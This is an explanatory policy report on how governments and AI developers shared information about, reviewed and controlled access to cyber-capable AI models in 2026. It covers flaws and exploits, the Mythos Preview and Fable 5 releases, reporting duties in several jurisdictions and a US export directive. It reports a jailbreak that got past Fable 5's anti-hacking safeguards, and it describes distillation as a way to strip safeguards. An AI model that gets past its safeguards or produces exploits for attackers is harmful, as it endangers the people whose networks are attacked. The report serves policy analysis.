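# International coordination on AI models with dual-use cyber capabilities

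## What are cyber-capable AI models, and what could governments tell each other about them?

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose AI model that can find or exploit software flaws at or near the level of a human expert. A company can make one without intending to. Staff at the American developer Anthropic say they never trained Claude Mythos Preview, the best-known example, specifically for security work. Its skill followed from general gains in code, reasoning and the ability to work alone, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

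Cyber-capable AI models are dual-use, meaning they can help people protect networks or break into them. A model being tested in one country may soon be able to break into hospital and government ministry networks in another. During 2026, governments have been working out what, if anything, they should tell each other about such models.

### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the maker meant to prevent, such as reading other people's files or crashing the machine. An exploit is the program or sequence of steps that does it. Many vulnerabilities never become exploits. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for a large part of the internet, but Carlini and colleagues thought a working attack on it would be hard to build.

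A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. Once the maker publishes a patch, the vulnerability becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still open on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. N-days can be worse than zero-days because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they may write an exploit before users install the update.

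The same skill helps defenders and attackers because both need to find flaws in software. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might break, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a description of the bug, steps to reproduce it and a demonstration exploit. The software's maker can use that report to fix the bug, but it also gives a criminal most of what they need to break in. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

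Letting models find and fix flaws but stopping them from writing exploits would not cleanly separate defensive from offensive use, because trying to exploit a flaw can show defenders how serious it is. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a flaw that might have looked harmless from the code alone, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the protection didn't apply there. Defenders with a thousand bug reports need this kind of information to decide what to fix first.

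Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more is unsettled. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more eventually, as they did with fuzzers (tools that feed a program random input until it crashes), but they concede that attackers could have the advantage for a while if developers release models carelessly. They work for the company that sells the model, and their forecast rests on one historical analogy. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) worries about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Many of them weren't worth a skilled attacker's time before, but they may become targets once a model can carry out most of an attack.

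### The release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, under which selected organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and The Decoder put the total at about 50 companies. Most of the named partners are American, but Anthropic did not name the other organisations, so their nationalities are unclear.

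The company reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. When it made the announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. A private company therefore held a long list of unpatched vulnerabilities in software that practically every government runs, and it also decided who else could use the model to find more. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could check very little of this, because publishing the details would have helped attackers.

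Whether Mythos Preview was a sudden jump is still disputed. The answer matters for notification because governments can prepare for a trend more easily than for a surprise. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says the model was on trend. He points out that university researchers had already found 15 zero-days with AI models in the spring of 2025, and that Google's system found roughly 20 later that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, takes a middle view. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, as reprinted by OODA Loop, it calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

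Anthropic's concern was narrower. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join those into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason for the limited release. The company's previous model produced a working exploit for known Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The examples behind Meserole's trend line are about finding flaws and writing code, so the two accounts can both be right.

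Other governments were concerned about access. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, sets out who had access in early June. US agencies and AISI had Anthropic's model. Anthropic had offered it to the EU after talks, and had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. OpenAI was giving the European Commission access to its own restricted cyber model. Most governments and central banks had neither model, although Anthropic later widened its programme. Chatham House describes a fear that they would end up depending on American firms for their security.

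### Why the risk crosses borders

Countries run the same software. The Linux kernel runs most of the world's servers, OpenBSD runs firewalls, and a handful of browsers account for nearly everyone's web traffic, so a flaw in any of these programs affects users in every country. One of the bugs Mythos Preview found, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine in any country just by connecting to it.

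Attacks can also spread further than the attackers intend. In 2017 a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) disrupted hospitals across England and hit over 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Chatham House cites this case to argue that countries need trusted technical information and back channels before a crisis begins.

The models themselves can also cross borders. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole warns that this transfers the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download and run it, and no government can recall it.

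Some states are still more exposed than others. AISI found that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. That is reassuring for states whose agencies patch quickly and monitor their systems, but states with old equipment and few specialists are at greater risk and are probably less likely to be on any access list.

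### What a state could report, and under what arrangement

"Sharing information about AI" can mean at least four different things.

A state could report what a model was able to do in testing. Such a warning needn't name any target, and it becomes outdated when the next model arrives.

A government could tell others which model a developer plans to release, when, and to whom. These details are a commercial secret until launch and nearly useless afterwards.

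A government could report a software flaw. Sharing such a report is dangerous until a patch exists, because each extra recipient could leak it, and a government that learns of a zero-day may prefer to keep it for its own spies. Researchers already have a procedure for reporting flaws directly to software makers. Anthropic has human experts check its most serious findings, then passes them to the maintainers and sets itself a limit of 90 plus 45 days before it publishes. For flaws it can't yet discuss, the company has published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but once the document is released, anyone can confirm that the two match. States could publish hashes to prove that they knew of a flaw on a given date, though nobody could use a hash to work out which machines to protect.

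Finally, a state could report an incident. Speed matters most for these reports, and the first one will often be incomplete because the victim may not know who was behind the attack or whether an AI model was involved.

These facts can be shared under three kinds of arrangement. Notification means one party tells another a specified fact by a set deadline, without asking permission. Review means a government or its institute examines a model before or after release, with or without the power to delay it. Access means an organisation or state can use a model that its developer withholds from others.

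A government can have one of these without the others. It could, for example, receive timely notice of a new model but have no way to use it to check its own systems. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) that the two countries agreed in late September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which is a form of notification. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), on the news aggregator Head Topics. Exchanging methods does not let either side examine the other's models, so it falls short of review.

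| Term | What it is | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability found in testing | Fact to report | Anthropic's staff find that Mythos Preview can build complete attacks from separate flaws |
| Planned release | Fact to report | A developer offers US agencies a model for 30 days of testing before launch, under a voluntary scheme |
| Software flaw | Fact to report | Anthropic tells OpenBSD's maintainers about the 27-year-old bug, and they patch it |
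| Incident | Fact to report | Google discloses that a criminal group used AI to find a software flaw |
| Notification | Arrangement | The US-China channel for AI-related incidents |
| Review | Arrangement | AISI runs Mythos Preview through simulated cyberattacks |
| Access | Arrangement | Project Glasswing |

### Main events, April to December 2026

Since September the US government has used "Super Intelligence" (SI) in official texts where other governments write "artificial intelligence".

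- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- April: AISI publishes its evaluation of Mythos Preview.
- 30 April: AISI publishes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Meserole cites.
- May: At a summit in Beijing, the United States and China say they will reopen the government dialogue on AI safety that had paused in 2024, as Chatham House notes.
- Early June: President Trump signs an executive order asking developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, on a voluntary basis.
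- June: The US government issues an export directive that bears on foreign users of these models.
- June: G7 leaders discuss a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.
- 1 September: News breaks that Washington will press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, as reported by Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.
- Early September: A G20 innovation meeting ends in a consensus that includes the United States, China and Russia, according to Bethular (2026), in *La reunion de innovación del G20 y el consenso con Estados Unidos*.
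- By 26 September: The United States and China agree on the channel for AI-related incidents.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens a three-tier Cyber Verification Program and says Glasswing members will move into one of its tiers.
- 13 October: Officials of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) discuss cyber threats in Singapore, according to IANS's *Quad officials discuss strengthening capabilities to deter cyber threats* (2026).
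- 10 November: Bessent describes the planned US-China dialogue in a speech in New York.
- 17 November: Quad leaders in Manila back an "SI Accelerator" and announce closer cybersecurity cooperation in a text on the website of the Prime Minister of Australia, *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026).
- 19 November: Xi Jinping, meeting Trump in Shenzhen, calls for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
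- 20 November: Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI with China and gives no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
- 20 November: Bessent says both presidents want a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- December: Britain prepares to take over the G20 presidency and seeks an AI safety "pact", according to a Greek summary of a Politico report, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.
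- 14–15 December: G20 leaders are due to meet at Trump National Doral, near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

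## What do developers have to tell their own governments?

A government can warn others only about what it knows, and it usually knows little about a new model unless the developer tells it. No federal law in the United States, home of Anthropic and OpenAI, requires a developer to report a model's cyber abilities before release. The EU and California have binding duties, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Britain relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. China requires filings, but officials designed them mainly to control what the public sees from chatbots.

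Only the EU's law expressly allows officials to pass a developer's confidential information to foreign regulators.

### The US executive order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. His administration had earlier cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government, as the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports. The order restored some of that information-sharing, but only for companies that choose to take part.

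The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to build the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testing centre, has only a consulting role.

A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

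The government's early access lasts at most 30 days and ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Press accounts usually shorten this to "30 days before release", which omits both details. If the scheme had existed in April, the government's early access to Mythos Preview would have ended before the other Glasswing members got the model.

An earlier draft had a 90-day period. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could fit that into their normal launch preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also wrote that the scheme should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not routine updates. The order contains no such test, and the actual threshold is classified.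 If agencies apply Sacks's reading, they could miss a series of small improvements that add up to a large one. Meserole's argument that Mythos Preview followed the existing trend makes this a practical worry.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm any that are found and distribute patches. A developer that finds thousands of zero-days therefore has a federal office to work with, though this too is voluntary.

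A company that ignores all this faces no penalty. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The order also neither permits nor forbids sharing with other states, including allies. It allows agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Government access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so an agency that wanted to brief the British or Japanese government might need the developer's agreement as well as clearance to release classified results. The order sets no nationality rule for trusted partners, though the export directive that followed later in June bears on that question.

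### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

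More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked for the release of the White House AI framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it, according to Semafor's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

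The known details of the framework concern procedure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted its Astra model for testing under the framework. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios's unnamed sources, adds that the framework exempts open-source models. If this second-hand report is true, the exemption would be a large gap, because only a test before release could prevent harm from an open-weight model.

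The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would lengthen a process that its supporters wanted to keep short, though the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

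The secrecy also means that if Washington doesn't warn foreign governments about a new American model, they can't tell whether the model passed the tests, fell below the threshold or never went through the process.

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September does little to change this. Under it, companies set up internal controls and a team to run them, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The auditor's findings go to the company's board. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility and says the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promise, but notes that the accord leaves the government's role unclear. On 3 December the signatories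 agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The administration has renamed CAISI, the civilian testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has no permanent head, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research. Foreign governments therefore no longer have new public reports from the centre to learn from. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

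Congress could turn any of this into law, but according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), progress will probably be slow even after Democrats take control next year.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing use well ahead, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished.

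That makes it an early warning, though not a very informative one. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, but may not yet know whether the model can write exploits.

Developers give a fuller account under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that they can follow to show they comply with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards around the time they put it on the EU market. Offensive cyber ability is one of four risks every signatory must examine. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

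Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

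The first report can be short. The developer updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is open, then submits a final report within 60 days of the incident's end. This approach is sensible because early reports are often incomplete.

However, a dangerous test result does not count as a serious incident. If a developer's own tests show that a model can break into banks, but nobody has yet used it to do so, the deadline for reporting incidents doesn't apply. The finding should instead reach Brussels in the model report, perhaps months later.

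The Act also covers only models that a company places on the EU market. A developer that withholds its strongest model from European customers may not have to tell the Commission anything about it, even if people elsewhere could use the model to attack European networks. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to the EU after talks, which suggests that the law alone hadn't secured access. The Commission also couldn't yet fine anyone, because the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers over these models. Those powers include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

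The EU has the clearest rule of any regime here on sharing information abroad. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Its fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange such information with foreign regulators where necessary, if the two sides already have a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. The EU could pass a model report to Japan, for example, if they had such an arrangement. The rule covers "regulatory authorities", and it is doubtful that an intelligence agency such as the NSA would qualify.

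### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a binding American reporting duty. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

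The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a cyberattack can count as the outcome of a "catastrophic risk", but only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack must also have happened without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a hospital's network would probably fall outside that part of the law, even though many defenders expect this kind of misuse.

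Larger developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, every three months by default. This is one of the few rules anywhere that can apply to a model before its release. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report, which foreign officials can read.

California officials may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The statute does not mention foreign governments. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed, which will be of little use as a warning.

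When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said it would require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't yet require any reports. It creates no channel for sharing reports with other countries. A state would have difficulty creating one by itself, because the US Constitution requires Congress's consent for agreements between a state and a foreign power.

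Federal politics could disrupt both laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI regulation, the Los Angeles Times notes. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but this one signals that the administration will fight these rules. California would also naturally go through the federal government to get a report to an ally.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law that requires developers to submit models for testing or report what the models can do. AISI gets access because companies agree to give it, and they could stop without breaking any AI law. AISI has used this access well, publishing evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 within weeks of each other.

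Developers give AISI information without a statute requiring it, so no statute sets out where AISI may send it. What AISI can tell another government depends on its agreements with developers, secrecy rules and ordinary law about confidential information. AISI and its American counterpart published joint test results in late 2024, so sharing is possible when the company and both governments want it.

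Chinese developers face more paperwork. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The algorithm filing is formally due within ten working days after the service begins, but in practice regulators expect to approve a model before it launches.

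Beijing would learn little about a model's hacking ability from these filings. The technical standard that Chinese authorities issued in 2024 for the assessments lists 31 risks, including subversive content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. It does not list the ability to find software flaws. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad.

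China's older cybersecurity rules are more relevant. Since 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report significant cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These incident deadlines are far shorter than any of the Western ones above. However, both sets of rules cover products and networks in general rather than targeting AI developers.

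The 2021 rules also forbid people and organisations from sharing unpublished flaws they find with anyone overseas except the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model found a zero-day in a European hospital system could therefore tell the system's maker but not a European government. The ban doesn't expressly bind the Chinese state. The 2023 rules on AI services contain no procedure for sharing filings abroad, and they require officials to keep commercial and state secrets confidential.

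### The duties compared

| Regime | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (voluntary) | NSA director designates a "covered frontier model" | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal government | None |
| EU AI Act, notification | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or will | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Two weeks | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
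| EU Code of Practice, model report | Model goes on the EU market | Risks, tests and safeguards | Around market launch | AI Office | None of its own, though the Act's fines can apply |
| EU AI Act and code, incidents | Serious incident | Events, harm, the model's role, the response | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As for notification |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
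| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | Description of the incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats |
| UK (voluntary) | Developer agrees to testing | Access to the model | None | AISI | None |
| China, AI services | Public service able to influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm details | Before launch in practice | Cyberspace Administration | Warning, correction order or suspension |
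| China, software flaws | Maker learns of a flaw in its product | Technical details of the flaw | Two days | Industry ministry | Fines under cybersecurity law |

The binding deadlines are mostly for reporting harm that has already happened or the size of a training run. Governments learn what an unreleased model can do to a network mainly through the voluntary American and British schemes, which are also the ones without a written rule for passing that information on.

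### What the companies tell each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about serious AI risks with one another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in the pilot. The agreement covers weaknesses in the models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

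Offensive cyber ability is one of those capabilities, so Anthropic could use the channel to warn OpenAI about a result like Mythos Preview's. The category for weaknesses covers only ways to defeat a model's own safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD would not belong there because it is in ordinary software.

Recipients may use information shared through the forum only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents. The list does not include passing the information to a government, so a warning can reach five rival companies without reaching any government. The forum says it is exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners".

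The forum justifies this caution by arguing that companies will share less if what they tell each other can trigger a legal duty to report. It also had to design the agreement around competition law. This is an industry body's view of rules that would bind its members, but the incentive is real. A company lawyer who sees that an informal warning might start a 72-hour reporting deadline will probably advise against sending it. The forum also reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year, but gives no example that an outsider could check.

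Membership is another limit. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the September accord but aren't in the pilot, and neither is any Chinese or European developer.

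## Who decides which foreign users may have these models?

For the first two months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic chose who could use it, though the US government reportedly objected to some of its plans. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took over part of that decision. It used export-control law to bar foreign nationals everywhere from the company's two newest models, then restored access in stages. A foreign bank or cyber agency can now get such a model only if a private company selects it and the US government does not object.

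### Project Glasswing goes abroad

In mid-May, AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, according to *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026), an essay republished by the think tank ORF America. The White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from adding more users over concerns about security and proliferation. No law then prevented the company from sharing the model, so any such block was informal.

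On 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order on voluntary testing, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme's roughly 50 initial partners. It did not name the organisations or the countries. An unnamed source gave the Financial Times 14 country names, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

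Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to allocate a scarce tool, because one fix by a large supplier protects all its customers. But a small country's water company would rarely qualify, even if it badly needed help.

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May. In early June, ENISA was not yet a user, and the two sides were still working out how it would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

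### The directive of 12 June

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which National Law Review explains are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that limit its use for hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a restricted group with some of those safeguards removed.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

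The government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that users could get past the safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. US officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Engadget, 2026).

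Anthropic disagreed with officials about what the jailbreak proved. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers still had an equivalent one. Neither account is neutral, since Anthropic had a product to defend and the officials had a decision to justify.

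The government's decision process doesn't settle this question either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global reported. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a "last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

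US allies got no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission also appealed to the White House.

The same article reports that the order cut off ENISA and NATO, but this appears to be wrong about ENISA. Agence Europe described an offer whose terms were still open, and the article itself mentions talks only days earlier about giving ENISA access. The agency lost the prospect of using the model and had to resume negotiations with a company that now needed a licence to grant access.

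### Access returns in stages

After two weeks of daily talks with Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. According to Engadget, Semafor reported that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but it did not restore access for institutions abroad.

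*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how states can cope with depending on American and Chinese models, reports that Fable 5 returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The public abroad therefore regained access within three weeks, while foreign institutions that wanted the stronger model for defence were still waiting.

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Arguments over the type and scope of access had begun before the directive, so the US government was responsible for only part of the delay.

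In the same month, Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, although it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch. A British government source told the Financial Times that officials feared this would happen again, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic made this decision freely or under American pressure.

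### Can using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular product. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one without publishing a draft rule or asking for comments. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China. The letters are confidential, and the public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

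The letter gave two legal grounds, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

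The ban reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Japanese engineer in California counts as exporting it to Japan. The rule does not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

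It's much less clear that someone who sends a prompt to a model has received any technology. The weights would count as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that the company may need those employees to fix the safeguards.

Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working exploit could fit that definition. But the letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of what users asked.

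For ordinary use, the government's case is weak. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the software wasn't transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS didn't already have it.

The government could argue that access to a model gives away its technology because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs. If that risk doesn't make the program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

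Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The letter took effect within hours and courts rarely act that fast, so even a good legal argument is little help to foreign users in the meantime.

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality

The provider of an online service usually knows who pays for an account but seldom knows the citizenship of each person who uses the account. A bank in New York may buy access to Fable 5, build it into a coding tool and give that tool to staff and contractors from a dozen countries. All their requests reach Anthropic under the bank's name.

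Many requests come from software rather than directly from a person. The National Law Review warned companies to look for automated agents and internal software that might send data to the banned models. To comply fully, Anthropic would have had to check the passports of its customers' employees and trace which of them had started each program. On a Friday evening, it had no time to build a system for this. Companies that reached the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier.

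The letter of 26 June avoided most of this problem by attaching a list of approved organisations and exempting "their foreign national employees", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Anthropic could now check whether an organisation was on the list without checking its employees' nationalities.

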